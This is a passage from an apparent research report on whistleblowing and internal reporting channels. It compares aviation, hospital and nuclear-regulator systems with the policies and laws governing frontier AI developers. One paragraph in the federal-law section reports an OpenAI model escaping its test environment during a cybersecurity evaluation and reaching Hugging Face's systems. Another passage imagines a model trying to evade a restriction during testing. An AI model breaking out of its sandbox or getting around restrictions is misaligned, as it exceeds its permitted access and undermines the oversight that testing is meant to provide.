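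Protection from retaliation or a better hotline would do little about this kind of silence, because the nurses were not afraid and did not think they had anything to report. Engineers are at least as proud of their workarounds as nurses are. If the server that runs a safety test keeps crashing, an engineer may run a shorter version of the test on another machine. The launch goes ahead and everyone thanks her, but the company does not discover that its testing system is inadequate until someone less conscientious is on duty.

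### Collecting more than anyone can learn from

Hospitals in many countries copied aviation's reporting systems after 2000. Carl Macrae (2016), who had studied how airlines investigate close calls, argued in *The problem with incident reporting* that hospitals had copied the wrong parts and collected far more information than they had learned from. Hospitals encouraged staff to report everything and treated the number of reports as a measure of safety. In aviation's better systems, staff look for reports that reveal something new, then put most of their effort into investigating them and fixing the problems they find.

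The number of reports supports Macrae's argument. When he wrote, England's national system was receiving well over a million incident reports a year. NASA received 106,087 in 2023, about 408 per working day, and two experts read each one. England's health service would have needed more than ten times as many experts to give its reports the same attention. Without them, it could mostly just sort incidents into categories and count them.

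Macrae's article makes an argument and doesn't report a trial, so it doesn't show how much more a hospital would learn if it collected fewer reports. If a hospital asks for fewer, staff may leave out a dull incident that would have completed a pattern, and those who are afraid to report could use the new policy as an excuse not to. His criticism is strongest where an organisation has reports that nobody has read, since collecting more can't help.

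England's health service also tried giving staff a person to talk to. After a scandal over poor care at Stafford Hospital, the barrister Robert Francis recommended in *Freedom to Speak Up* (2015) that every hospital trust appoint someone to receive staff concerns. Trusts have had these Freedom to Speak Up Guardians since 2016. A guardian listens to the worker, takes the concern to someone in the trust who can act, and checks that the worker gets an answer. Guardians don't normally investigate concerns themselves, and they work for the trust they may have to challenge.

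Staff do use the guardians. The National Guardian's Office, which supported the guardians and collected their figures, counted 7,087 cases in 2017–18 and 32,167 in 2023–24. Only about one in ten of the later cases was anonymous, compared with more than half at the median organisation in NAVEX's data. That may mean workers trust the guardians, although it is also harder to stay anonymous when talking to someone in person. About a fifth of the cases involved patient safety or quality of care, a much larger share than safety concerns make up on commercial hotlines. Many more concerned how colleagues behaved.

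The evidence on results is less encouraging. In the health service's 2023 staff survey, about 62 percent of respondents felt safe raising any concern, but only about half were confident that their organisation would address it. Both figures had barely changed in two years, while the guardians' caseload kept growing. The survey covers all staff, most of whom have never used a guardian, so the results don't establish whether those who did got a better response.

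In July 2025 Penny Dash's review of patient safety bodies recommended abolishing the National Guardian's Office and moving its functions elsewhere, and the government agreed. Trusts are to keep their local guardians, but guardians who challenge their own employers will lose a separate national office that could support them.

### Written dissent at the nuclear regulator

People in hospitals and airlines usually agree that a wrong dose or a near collision is a failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, also has to deal with experts who disagree, given the same evidence, about whether a plant is safe. An NRC employee who thinks the agency has taken the wrong position on a technical, legal or policy question can file a differing professional opinion, even if nobody has broken a rule.

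The NRC expects an employee who disagrees with an agency position to discuss it informally first. If that fails, she states in writing what the position is, why she disagrees, and what she thinks could happen if it does not change. Managers then appoint a panel, normally three people who know the subject and took no part in the decision. The employee can suggest candidates for one of the seats. The panel interviews her and writes a report with recommendations. A senior manager, usually the head of the responsible office, issues a decision and must give reasons. She can appeal, in most cases to the agency's most senior staff official, and when the case is over she can ask the NRC to publish the file.

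Michael Peck, a former senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used this process in 2013. New research suggested that earthquakes on nearby faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for. Peck argued that the reactors should not run until the operator had shown that essential equipment would survive such shaking. The panel disagreed, partly because engineers had already assessed the plant against a stronger earthquake from another fault. The NRC rejected his opinion in May 2014 and his appeal that September.

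Peck lost, but he received a technical answer to his technical objection, and outsiders can now read both. An employee who writes to a hotline about a weak safety test rarely gets that much. But the process took more than a year, during which the reactors kept running. The panel had not made the original decision, but its members and the officials who ruled on the case all worked for the same agency. That offers little reassurance to someone who believes the whole agency has accepted too much risk.

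In 2016 seven NRC engineers went outside the agency's internal process to raise concerns about an electrical design flaw in almost all US reactors. They signed a petition as private citizens, using a procedure meant for the public, which suggests that they did not expect the internal routes to be enough.

Staff have mixed views of the process. Surveys for the agency's inspector general have repeatedly found employees less positive about the formal routes for dissent than about raising a concern with their own supervisor. The NRC's *Study of Reprisal and Chilling Effect* (2018) found that some people who had used those routes believed managers had punished them, for instance with lower performance ratings or lost promotions. Colleagues who heard about this became more reluctant to dissent. These are perceptions, and a performance rating can fall for other reasons. But anyone who files a differing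 opinion must argue the case by name, so everyone in the agency knows who filed it. The process gives dissenters a hearing, but it protects them much less than ASRS protects pilots.

### How far AI developers resemble airlines, hospitals and regulators

United's near miss mattered to TWA because both airlines flew the same approach. AI developers train different models, but they face many of the same hazards, and a flaw in a common type of safety test would concern all of them. An airline loses nothing by telling competitors that a chart is confusing, but a developer that explains how its test failed may reveal what its next model can do, how it trained the model, or how to get past the safeguards. NASA can make a report safe to publish by removing names and places, whereas the most useful part of an AI report may be the information that the developer needs to keep secret.

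There are also too few AI developers for ASRS's methods to hide where a report came from. Hundreds of airlines and thousands of private pilots can land at the same airport, so a report with the names removed is hard to trace. If only one company has released a model of a certain size that month, readers can easily identify it from a report about that model, even without its name. A shared system would also get far fewer reports than NASA does, and many of the people qualified to analyse them work for the developers.

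Confidentiality inside a company is as fragile in aviation as it would be for an engineer who reported a skipped test at an AI developer. John Goglia, a former member of the NTSB, told Pierobon that colleagues can usually work out who wrote a safety report from its subject, and that the organisation's response matters more than confidentiality. The second point may hold for mechanics with a union and a protected reporting programme, but an engineer in a team of four has neither.

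The FAA could encourage pilots to report by offering to waive penalties, because it was the body that might punish them. AI engineers have no licence for a regulator to suspend, and they mostly fear their employers. SB 53's penalties fall on the company, so a government that waived them for developers that reported their own mistakes might receive more reports from legal departments, but it would not make engineers' jobs any more secure.

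Aviation also has clearer standards for failure, such as whether an aircraft was below its minimum altitude. Even so, the FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter between aircraft, and after the Potomac collision the NTSB asked it to write one and to publish a database of such events. AI developers are much further from agreeing on what counts as a near miss. If a model tries to get around a restriction during testing and fails, one company may record it as a dangerous incident and another as a successful safeguard. Differences in their pooled reports would then reflect their definitions more than their models' behaviour.

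Harm to users after release is easier to recognise, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting it to government. They point out that existing regulators could act on some of the reported harms without new powers. Such a system would not catch the skipped test, which hurt nobody, or the test that was too weak to reveal a danger. A complaint about a weak test is close to the disputes that the NRC's panels hear. A developer could answer it in writing without sharing anything with competitors or first agreeing with them on a definition of failure. But Peck waited fourteen months for his final answer, and in that time an AI company may replace the model in question with a more capable one.

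## Surveys and interviews with technology workers

Technology companies publish much less about their reporting channels than airlines or hospitals do, so researchers have mostly relied on surveys and interviews with workers. The most detailed studies date from around 2022 and cover ordinary software firms and the ethics teams of large technology companies. Evidence from frontier AI developers is more recent and more limited, and most of it comes from a group that campaigns for better channels.

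### What happened when engineers objected

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they had to work on, what they did about those concerns, how the matter ended, and what had made it easier or harder to act. They advertised the survey on Twitter, programming message boards, software ethics channels and the Stack Overflow blog, and in person at a developers' meetup. They received 115 responses between May and August 2022, and interviewed 21 of the respondents. The respondents had been coding for 17 years on average, and 35 worked at firms with at least 1,000 employees.

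The most common concerns were about military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). The outcome depended partly on how much of the business a concern called into question.

| What the concern called into question | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | An error in a safety simulation for construction cranes | The company investigated and found a data-entry mistake |
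| One feature | Rounding map coordinates in a way that could wrongly deny people flood insurance | The client said she didn't care, a manager threatened to fire the engineer, and he quit |
| A whole product | Telecoms equipment that an engineer suspected a spy agency was using | He felt powerless because the product was already in use, and put in less effort |
| The whole business | Payday lending | The engineer saw no point in objecting, since that would mean asking the founders to shut down |

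The crane company investigated quickly because several accidents had already put everyone on edge, and it could correct the data without changing its business. Argyris's theory of threatening errors predicts this pattern, but four stories can only illustrate it. The pattern could also arise because fixing a bug costs less than changing a business model.

Managers sometimes agreed with a concern but still did not act on it. One engineer objected to an app that would track workers everywhere through their own phones, and suggested turning the tracking off when they left the site. His manager agreed that the firm could not monitor people's comings and goings, but rejected the change as too much work.

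Others refused the work, asked for a different project, deliberately built systems badly, or left. One contractor who resigned later heard that the client had cancelled the project. He thought the client did so because losing a developer had made the consulting firm look incapable of managing the project. If he was right, his resignation stopped the work, but the client didn't learn from it what was wrong with the project. Hirschman saw this as the weakness of resignations.

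Engineers found it easier to object if they had savings or parents who could support them, and harder if they had debt, dependents or a work visa tied to the job. A friendly boss could also make it harder, so a pleasant workplace doesn't prove that people will speak up. One engineer found it easier to challenge his manager when working remotely because he cared less what the manager thought.

Widder and colleagues did not ask about hotlines or compliance teams, and none of the five kinds of action they describe involves either. Their study is mainly evidence about telling a manager or a client, the most ordinary internal channel. It also provides little evidence about the largest companies, since only one of the 21 interviewees worked for a "Big Tech" firm at the time.

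### Staff whose job is to raise concerns

Some large technology companies employ people to find ethical problems in their AI products. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, asked such people what made this work difficult. They contacted more than 150 professionals, found at industry events, on LinkedIn and through referrals, and 25 took part. Many of the others declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from their company's lawyers. Four of the 25 worked in machine learning without an ethics role. The participants' companies had between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees.

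The ethics staff mostly found their colleagues friendly and willing to help, but rarely had the authority to delay a product. Teams often consulted them only after training a model and shortly before releasing it, when any serious objection threatened the launch date. A former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if that meant getting in the way of a launch.

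Companies also judged teams by numbers such as revenue or monthly users, and expected ethics staff to justify their work with similar numbers. An intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged said his team had to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down, but he never saw evidence strong enough to prove this. An engineer with a safety concern about a new model would similarly have to prove a future harm to people who can already measure the cost of delay.

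The same intern had three bosses in three months, because the company kept reorganising its teams. He could not find out what earlier staff had tried, so he risked repeating it. Even when no one suppresses anything, an organisation can lose knowledge in this way that Argyris and Schön thought it had to retain.

Some of the staff got results by describing ethical problems as something else. One very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams, and instead offered to help them make a better product. Widder and colleagues describe a researcher who feared that a system for identifying faces would be used for surveillance. He told his managers that the team was too short of staff to build it, and persuaded them to build an easier system that only checks whether two pictures show the same person. His managers did not learn about the danger of surveillance, so they could approve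 the original system once they had hired enough people.

Because so much depended on personal persuasion, individuals bore the risk themselves. One man had started the ethics work at his previous company and left when he realised that, if a problem surfaced around a launch, he would have to be the whistleblower, without protection. Several interviewees thought that people from marginalised groups faced more of this pressure. These people were often the most committed to the work, and some colleagues were hostile to them.

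Senior staff may see little of this. A director told Ali and colleagues that ethical issues "rarely surface" at his company because it was well managed, although academics had publicly criticised the company several times for racially biased algorithms. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. Six replies are far too few for an estimate, but they suggest that a team can exist for years without the people who run launches knowing whom to contact.

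### When workers protest together

Workers who cannot get a concern addressed alone sometimes act as a group. *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2021) identifies 25 collective actions over AI between 2010 and 2020 from a search of news archives. Most were open letters, and ten of the 25 were protests against specific corporate contracts. The protesters included engineers, researchers, data labellers and people whose work is directed by an algorithm, such as food-delivery riders.

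Nedzhvetskaya and Tan divide the handling of a harm into three steps. A worker or an ethics specialist identifies it, managers decide whether it counts as a harm and what to do, and then either someone treats the harm or workers contest the decision. Workers who contest it argue that the system harms them, that the company is misusing what they made, or that they know the system better than the people in charge. An engineer who thinks a safety test is too weak would mainly make the last argument.

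A group has more leverage than one person and can show managers that several employees share a concern, but companies have still retaliated against individual organisers. News archives can't show how often workers need to protest, because a concern that managers resolved before anyone wrote an open letter would not have made the news.

In *No Simple Fix*, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024) looked at what happened after AI harmed workers. They took 71 incidents from a public database, all involving a system used by the workers' own employer or by a platform they depended on for income. They counted an incident as fixed if the company repaired the system, stopped using it or compensated the workers. Their results imply that companies fixed 33 of the 71, or 46 percent. (Their summary of the data gives 26 percent, which does not fit the rest of the analysis.)

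In two groups of incidents, seven in total, workers had used only internal complaints, and the companies fixed all seven. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan warn against taking this as evidence that internal channels work well. A company has good reason to publicise a complaint that it resolved. A worker whose complaint fails may go to a journalist or a court, and the incident is then recorded as a media campaign or a lawsuit. The 30 famous cases that Beri and Baker studied have the opposite bias, because they leave out the internal reports that worked.

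### Insiders at frontier AI developers

More recent surveys suggest that unease is common among developers. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes research from Oslo based on a 2024 survey of 421 software developers by the firm RIWI. More than half had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company, though this need not mean that anyone did something reportable. IT Brew also says that most would ignore the problem if their employer put them in a compromising position. The real share could be higher, since the students in the Amsterdam experiment greatly overestimated their own willingness to report.

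The most direct evidence on frontier AI developers comes from AIWI, which interviewed current and former employees and contractors and ran an anonymous survey. A large share of the interviewees, across several companies, did not know about or understand their company's internal whistleblowing system. AIWI also found that staff suspected a report would be ineffective, or even a trap that would make their working lives harder. One survey respondent felt uncomfortable asking about the procedures. Another expected using official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said that managers automatically found out when someone took the internal whistleblowing training.

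AIWI does not say on its campaign page how many people it interviewed or surveyed, how it chose them, or what proportion it means by a "large share". It also has an interest in the findings, because it uses them to press AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. This is no reason to think AIWI invented them, but a group with this aim will tend to attract people who are unhappy with their company's channel and to quote their most striking comments.

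AIWI also reports that 100 percent of the frontier-lab employees in a survey were not confident that their concerns would be understood or acted on, and the missing sample size matters even more here. If three-quarters of all staff felt this way, a random sample of five would be unanimous about 24 percent of the time (0.75^5), while a random sample of 50 would almost never be. Without the number of respondents, we cannot tell whether the result shows near-universal distrust or only the views of a few people.

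Outside groups also have trouble surveying employees about internal channels. AIWI told Transformer that one AI company had sent it a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked the company's employees about these channels (*Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*). Staff who hear about such a letter may be less willing to answer the next survey.

AIWI designed a later survey for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. To keep out impostors without asking for names, AIWI recruits through routes it can verify, looks for odd patterns in how people complete the survey, and includes trivial questions that only insiders could answer. These checks help establish that respondents work at the companies, but the respondents may still not be typical employees. People who are afraid of leaving traces may also dislike a survey that monitors how they fill it in.

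### Who answers, and who doesn't

Nearly all of these studies relied on volunteers, and people with a story to tell are more likely to volunteer. Suppose, for example, that 100 of a developer's 1,000 employees distrust its reporting channel. If half of them answer a survey and only 5 percent of the other employees do, 50 of the 95 respondents will distrust the channel. That is 53 percent of respondents, compared with 10 percent of all staff.

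Fear can distort the result in the other direction. If only two of the 100 distrustful employees dare to answer, against the same 45 others, the measured rate of distrust will be about 4 percent. People who declined interviews with Ali and colleagues because of non-disclosure agreements may have had worse experiences than those who agreed. *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025) draws on interviews with 44 US technology workers who organise their colleagues. People who organise probably think they can change something, so those who have given up will be missing from the sample.

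Widder and colleagues say that their results cannot show how common any concern is. But a volunteer's account can still show that something happened and how. One engineer described a manager who agreed with him and then refused to pay for a fix, which shows that a manager can accept a concern without correcting the problem. A company can also act on the former insider's claim about training without a representative sample, by checking whether its own system shows managers who has signed up.

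### Pressure on people who use hotlines

General workforce surveys are much larger. Personnel Today reports that the polling company Ipsos surveyed 5,464 people in 53 countries for the Global Integrity Report by EY, an accounting and consulting firm. They worked in many industries, including technology. Of those who had used a whistleblowing hotline at a large international business or public body, 54 percent said they had faced pressure not to.

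This figure leaves out everyone who gave in to the pressure. If pressure stopped half of the people who experienced it, for every 100 people who used a hotline, another 54 wanted to but gave up. In that case, 108 of the 154 people who used or wanted to use a hotline, or 70 percent, had faced pressure. The survey doesn't show how many people gave up, or whether the pressure came from a manager threatening someone's career or a friend advising caution. Hotline records begin only when someone makes a report, so they would miss most of this pressure.

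EY also found that the number of organisations with hotlines had doubled since 2022. Nearly half of the board members thought speaking up had become easier, but only 26 percent of staff agreed. EY advises companies on integrity, so it benefits when boards worry about such gaps. Even so, directors who set up a channel are poor judges of how it feels to use one, as the director in Ali and colleagues' study also suggests.

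### Ignorance, fear and futility

People can report a problem only if they notice it. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, concludes that developers often do not realise how many ethical decisions they make. Those who do notice a problem may not report it because they do not know about the channel, fear retaliation, or expect nothing to change.

The claim that technology workers do not know their companies' internal reporting channels has the weakest evidence, which comes almost entirely from AIWI's interviews and includes no published numbers. The claim is also the easiest to test, since a company could ask a random sample of staff to find the reporting form and say who reads the submissions.

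The evidence for fear is broader. Engineers told Widder and colleagues about threats of dismissal, and one said that a director had told him his career in the aid sector was "pretty much over". EY's survey shows that pressure is common among hotline users in general. It is less clear whether staff at AI developers mostly fear dismissal or, like AIWI's respondent, something subtler.

The expectation that nothing will change has the best support in studies of technology workers, because these studies report what happened after workers raised concerns as well as what they believed. In Widder and colleagues' study, managers heard engineers' concerns but often did nothing. In Ali and colleagues' study, launch dates repeatedly took priority over the concerns of ethics staff. Ali and colleagues also cite a survey of algorithm auditors, 80 percent of whom had made recommendations that nobody carried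 out. Morrison and Milliken's suggestion that employees exaggerate the danger of speaking up does not explain these outcomes.

These findings are not evidence that futility keeps more people silent than fear does, because most people in the studies spoke up, and someone too frightened to tell a manager might also have been too frightened to tell a researcher. In the Hamburg game, where researchers could observe people who stayed silent as well as those who spoke up, fear had the larger effect.

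The obstacles also reinforce each other. An employee who is afraid to ask about the procedures will not learn them, and one who has never heard of a successful report has little reason to take a risk. Removing one obstacle may therefore achieve less than a company hopes. Suppose that half of an AI developer's staff know the channel, half are not afraid to use it and a fifth expect it to work, and that these three conditions are independent. If people report only when all three are met, 5 percent of those who notice a problem will report it. Teaching everyone about the channel would raise that to only 10 percent.

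## What laws and company policies require of AI developers' channels

OpenAI publishes its policy on internal reports and Anthropic publishes part of its own, so outsiders can now see how these two frontier AI developers tell staff they will handle a report. California and the European Union dictate some of the contents of such policies. The engineer's rights depend heavily on whether she complains that the company skipped the safety test or that the test was too weak anyway.

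### California's rules for internal channels

SB 53 covers developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Its rules on internal channels apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must let safety staff anonymously report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. They must send the reporter monthly updates and, at least once a quarter, share the reports and their responses with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

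The quarterly rule could counter the softening of bad news that Argyris described, though it will help less if directors receive only a one-line summary of each report. A report that arrives just after one update might also not reach the directors for three months, and the company could launch the model in the meantime. SB 53 sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, so a company could tell the engineer every month that it was still investigating.

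Safety staff can instead report to the California Attorney General. *SB 53* exempts these reports from California's public-records law, so journalists and competitors can't obtain them by filing a request.

Critics mainly object to how few people the law covers. Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents have these rights. Winshell (2025), in the San Francisco Public Press investigation *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces the narrow eligibility to late amendments. Scott Wiener, the state senator who sponsored the bill, indicated in an interview that he could not recall key details of the changes. Winshell also reports that the final version dropped any mention of outside auditors to check that companies followed their own safety plans. An auditor might have found the skipped test without anyone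 having to report it.

SB 53's narrow coverage matters less for the skipped test than the criticism suggests, because an older state law also protects employees whom SB 53 leaves out. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, explains that section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code already bans retaliation against any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to the government or to a person with authority over them. SB 53 made it unlawful for a large developer to ignore its published framework, so a product manager who reports the skipped test should have this older protection even though SB 53 does not count them as safety staff. But they would have no right to the anonymous channel or the monthly updates.

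An employee outside the safety team who thinks a lawful test is too weak has no protection under either law, because section 1102.5 protects only reports of violations. Safety staff have some protection, but only if the danger could be catastrophic. Section 1102.5 does not cover contractors, and LawAI notes that AI companies often use them for safety work such as red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). New York's law is broader in both the reports and the workers it protects.

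In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) criticises SB 53 but credits it with requiring a secure channel and protecting people who report internally. Federal law often does not protect such people.

### European deadlines and the AI Act

In the EU, an organisation with at least 50 workers must acknowledge a report within seven days. It then has three months to tell the reporter what it has done or plans to do. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has extended the whistleblower directive, including its ban on retaliation, to reports of breaches of the Act.

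This may help the engineer with her second complaint. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with methods that reflect the state of the art. If she works in Dublin and has reasonable grounds to think the test falls below that standard, she can report a suspected breach of the Act without having to show that more than 50 people might die. Courts have not yet decided what "state of the art" means for a test of a dangerous ability, so she would be taking some legal risk.

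The directive also protects contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former employees, so a contractor who tests models has more protection in Dublin than in San Francisco. Unlike SB 53, it sets a deadline for the company to answer. The two laws would work better together, since a whistleblower in California can wait indefinitely for a conclusion and one in Europe may hear nothing for three months.

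### Federal law and the bills in Congress

In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled that the ban on retaliation in the Dodd-Frank Act, the main financial reform after the 2008 crisis, protects only people who have reported to the SEC. The case concerned a vice-president who lost his job after telling senior managers, but not the SEC, about suspected violations of securities law. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists the ruling among the things AI insiders should consider before reporting internally.

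Someone who reports only internally at a listed company can still use the older Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days and cannot claim the double back pay that Dodd-Frank offers. An employee who suspects securities fraud therefore has good reason to report it to the SEC on the same day she tells her manager, even if the company would prefer to hear first. Neither law would normally help the engineer, because a weak safety test is not a securities violation, but they might if the company had misled investors about the test.

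Federal law has no general protection for private-sector employees who warn of a danger. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They argue that it is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body.

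The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would fill this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced it in May 2025. It would protect people who report a violation or a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, whether they tell Congress, the Justice Department or their own manager. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades, and that courts have not read it to require a catastrophe. The engineer's complaint about the weak test would therefore have a much better chance than under SB 53. Because the bill protects reports to a manager, AI staff would not face the problem that *Digital Realty* created. An employee who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double back pay.

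The bill has made little progress. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote to the chair of the committee responsible for the bill, urging support. But *S. 1792*, from the bill tracker Legisletter, shows no action between the bill's referral to that committee in May 2025 and June 2026. That June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower section. All three measures were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026. Koch, one of those colleagues, leads AIWI, so the group are campaigners as well as analysts.

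In October 2026 three House members introduced another bill, announced in Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). It would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies under the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices. The bill could protect an employee who knows that a developer has lied to customers about its test results, but someone who only thinks an honestly described test is too weak would have no wrongdoing to disclose.

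### OpenAI's two routes

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) separates misconduct from "AI safety concerns", which it defines as any good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Staff can report either kind to the Compliance team or through the Integrity Line, an online channel that accepts anonymous reports and lets Compliance reply without learning who wrote them. The company then handles misconduct reports and safety concerns differently.

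| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI tries to establish | Whether someone broke a law or company policy | Whether the right people decided, or are deciding, on sufficient information |
| Who handles it | An investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | Compliance, with experts on the subject |
| Formal investigation | Yes, if the allegation is credible | No |
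| Deadlines | Acknowledgement within 2 business days, update within 30 days | None |
| Possible results | Discipline; OpenAI also considers improvements to policies and processes | No further step, or escalation to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a board committee |
| Later check for retaliation | Possible after 30–45 days, for certain types of report | None specified |

The engineer's first complaint could fall under either route. OpenAI treats *intentional* breaches of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but it lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework", its safety framework, as an example of a safety concern. If a launch manager waived the test, the engineer is reporting misconduct. If somebody forgot to run it, she may only have a safety concern. She probably doesn't know which happened, and the company might have to look into the facts before it can tell whether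 her report qualifies for an investigation.

She can partly avoid this problem by mentioning SB 53. OpenAI counts any violation of law as misconduct, intentional or not, so a credible claim that the skipped test breached the state law should lead to an investigation. An employee who had read only the list of safety concerns could easily miss this.

Her second complaint is clearly a safety concern. The review that OpenAI offers makes some sense, because a compliance officer cannot judge whether a test can detect a model's ability to plan a cyberattack. If the people who approved the launch did not know about the weakness, compliance should find that out and tell them. If they knew and accepted the risk, the review helps her much less. Compliance could conclude that the right people had made an informed decision, and close the case without anyone having judged whether she was right about the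 test.

The US nuclear regulator's panels do judge that. When one ruled against Michael Peck, he received written reasons and could appeal. OpenAI doesn't promise written reasons or an appeal to staff who raise safety concerns, and it warns them that not every concern will be resolved to their complete satisfaction.

OpenAI also asks staff to consider, before complaining about a decision, whether the company made it with good intent, sound reasoning and "meaningful debate". If it did, OpenAI says, disagreement alone doesn't mean that something has gone wrong. This would spare Compliance many complaints about product strategy. But an engineer usually can't see what a launch committee discussed, and well-meaning people can debate a risk at length and still underestimate it.

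Only the misconduct route includes a step at which OpenAI considers changing its policies and processes, which is the closest the policy comes to double-loop learning. This is an odd place for the step, because a fraudulent expense claim may require only a dismissal, whereas a test that cannot detect what it should is a fault in the process itself. A safety concern that reached the board committee could lead to much larger changes than any misconduct case, but the policy lets Compliance and its experts decide whether a concern gets there, and gives the reporter no way to insist that it does.

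### Who outside OpenAI may hear a concern

OpenAI tells staff that they may report to an outside authority at any time without notifying the company first. Its examples include the SEC, the federal employment and labour agencies, Congress, and the California Attorney General's hotline. It recommends the hotline for breaches of SB 53 and for potentially catastrophic safety issues. It promises to protect anyone who uses these routes in good faith.

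All of these recipients are public bodies. The same policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including leaks to the media, as misconduct, alongside fraud and harassment. It also treats taking documents out of the company's systems as misconduct unless the law protects it. OpenAI (2026) says in the accompanying statement that it distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets, partly because its technology matters to US national security. That reason deserves some weight, since a detailed account of how a safeguard fails could help somebody get past it.

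The restriction causes the most difficulty when the concern is about safety. An engineer who suspects that a test is too weak may want a second opinion from an independent evaluator, an outside organisation that tests models, but she cannot share the test without permission. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders put anonymous questions to outside experts without revealing confidential information. An expert can say whether a general type of test is reliable, but would probably need the confidential details to judge the engineer's particular test.

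Staff in the EU have more freedom to go public. An appendix to OpenAI's policy says European law may protect them if the danger is imminent or manifest, or if reporting to an authority might expose them to retaliation or evidence might disappear. It says the law may also protect people who reported "internally and/or to a competent authority" and saw no appropriate action in time. The directive is stricter on this last point, because it requires them to have reported to an authority, either directly or after reporting internally. An employee who told only OpenAI, waited three months and then called a newspaper might not be protected.

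### What changed from the 2024 version

OpenAI's three-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) directed complaints about launches and research priorities to the teams responsible for those subjects, so a concern about a rushed launch could go to the people who had rushed it. Feedback to the person who raised the concern was discretionary. The policy also asked staff not to investigate concerns themselves, which could have discouraged an engineer from checking the logs before reporting a problem. The new version omits that request, sets deadlines for misconduct reports and makes Compliance responsible for reviewing safety concerns.

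The older version was stronger in one respect, because it banned staff from trying to find out who had sent an anonymous report. In the 2026 version, the company instead assures reporters that it cannot access the metadata that would identify them. This technical protection is useful, but a manager may still try to guess who wrote a report, which the older version prohibited.

The new policy also leaves out several things that SB 53 requires. AIWI could not find a commitment to monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, a notice of employees' rights, or a separate procedure for accusations against senior leaders. If an investigation took six months, the law would entitle a member of the safety staff to about six updates, while the policy provides for only two, one within 30 days and one at the end. OpenAI may do all these things anyway, but an employee who has only the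 policy would not know to expect them.

### Anthropic's channel for breaches of its safety framework

Anthropic publishes rules for one kind of internal report: suspected breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It issued a separate document on such reports in December 2025 and has since revised the commitments in the framework itself. In the July 2026 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises that staff can report by name or anonymously and can choose between at least two recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the framework, and an executive who does not report to that officer.

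A complaint about the officer must go to at least one board member. Under the December policy, such complaints went to the company's president, according to AIWI, so the route is now more independent of management.

Anthropic commits to investigating every report promptly, correcting confirmed breaches in proportion to their seriousness, and recording both the report and the findings. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including those investigators did not confirm. Including unconfirmed reports is useful because directors who saw only confirmed breaches could not tell whether staff had stopped reporting or investigators had stopped believing them. If a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly and may tell the public.

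It also commits not to use non-disparagement agreements, which bar people from criticising the company, in ways that could discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. Any such agreement must leave them free to reveal that it exists. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns has no equivalent.

The channel covers only what the framework covers, and the framework now contains fewer promises that Anthropic could break. In February 2026 Anthropic separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following those recommendations on its own. It describes the goals in its safety roadmaps as public targets rather than hard commitments. A new model that falls short of the industry recommendations would not in itself be a breach, even if an employee is right that it is dangerous. Many of the remaining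 promises are about procedure, such as publishing risk reports and having outsiders review some of them.

If a channel handles only breaches of a company's rules, the company can reduce the number of valid reports by loosening those rules, without becoming any safer or treating any reporter badly. A fall in confirmed breaches at Anthropic after February 2026 would therefore be hard to interpret.

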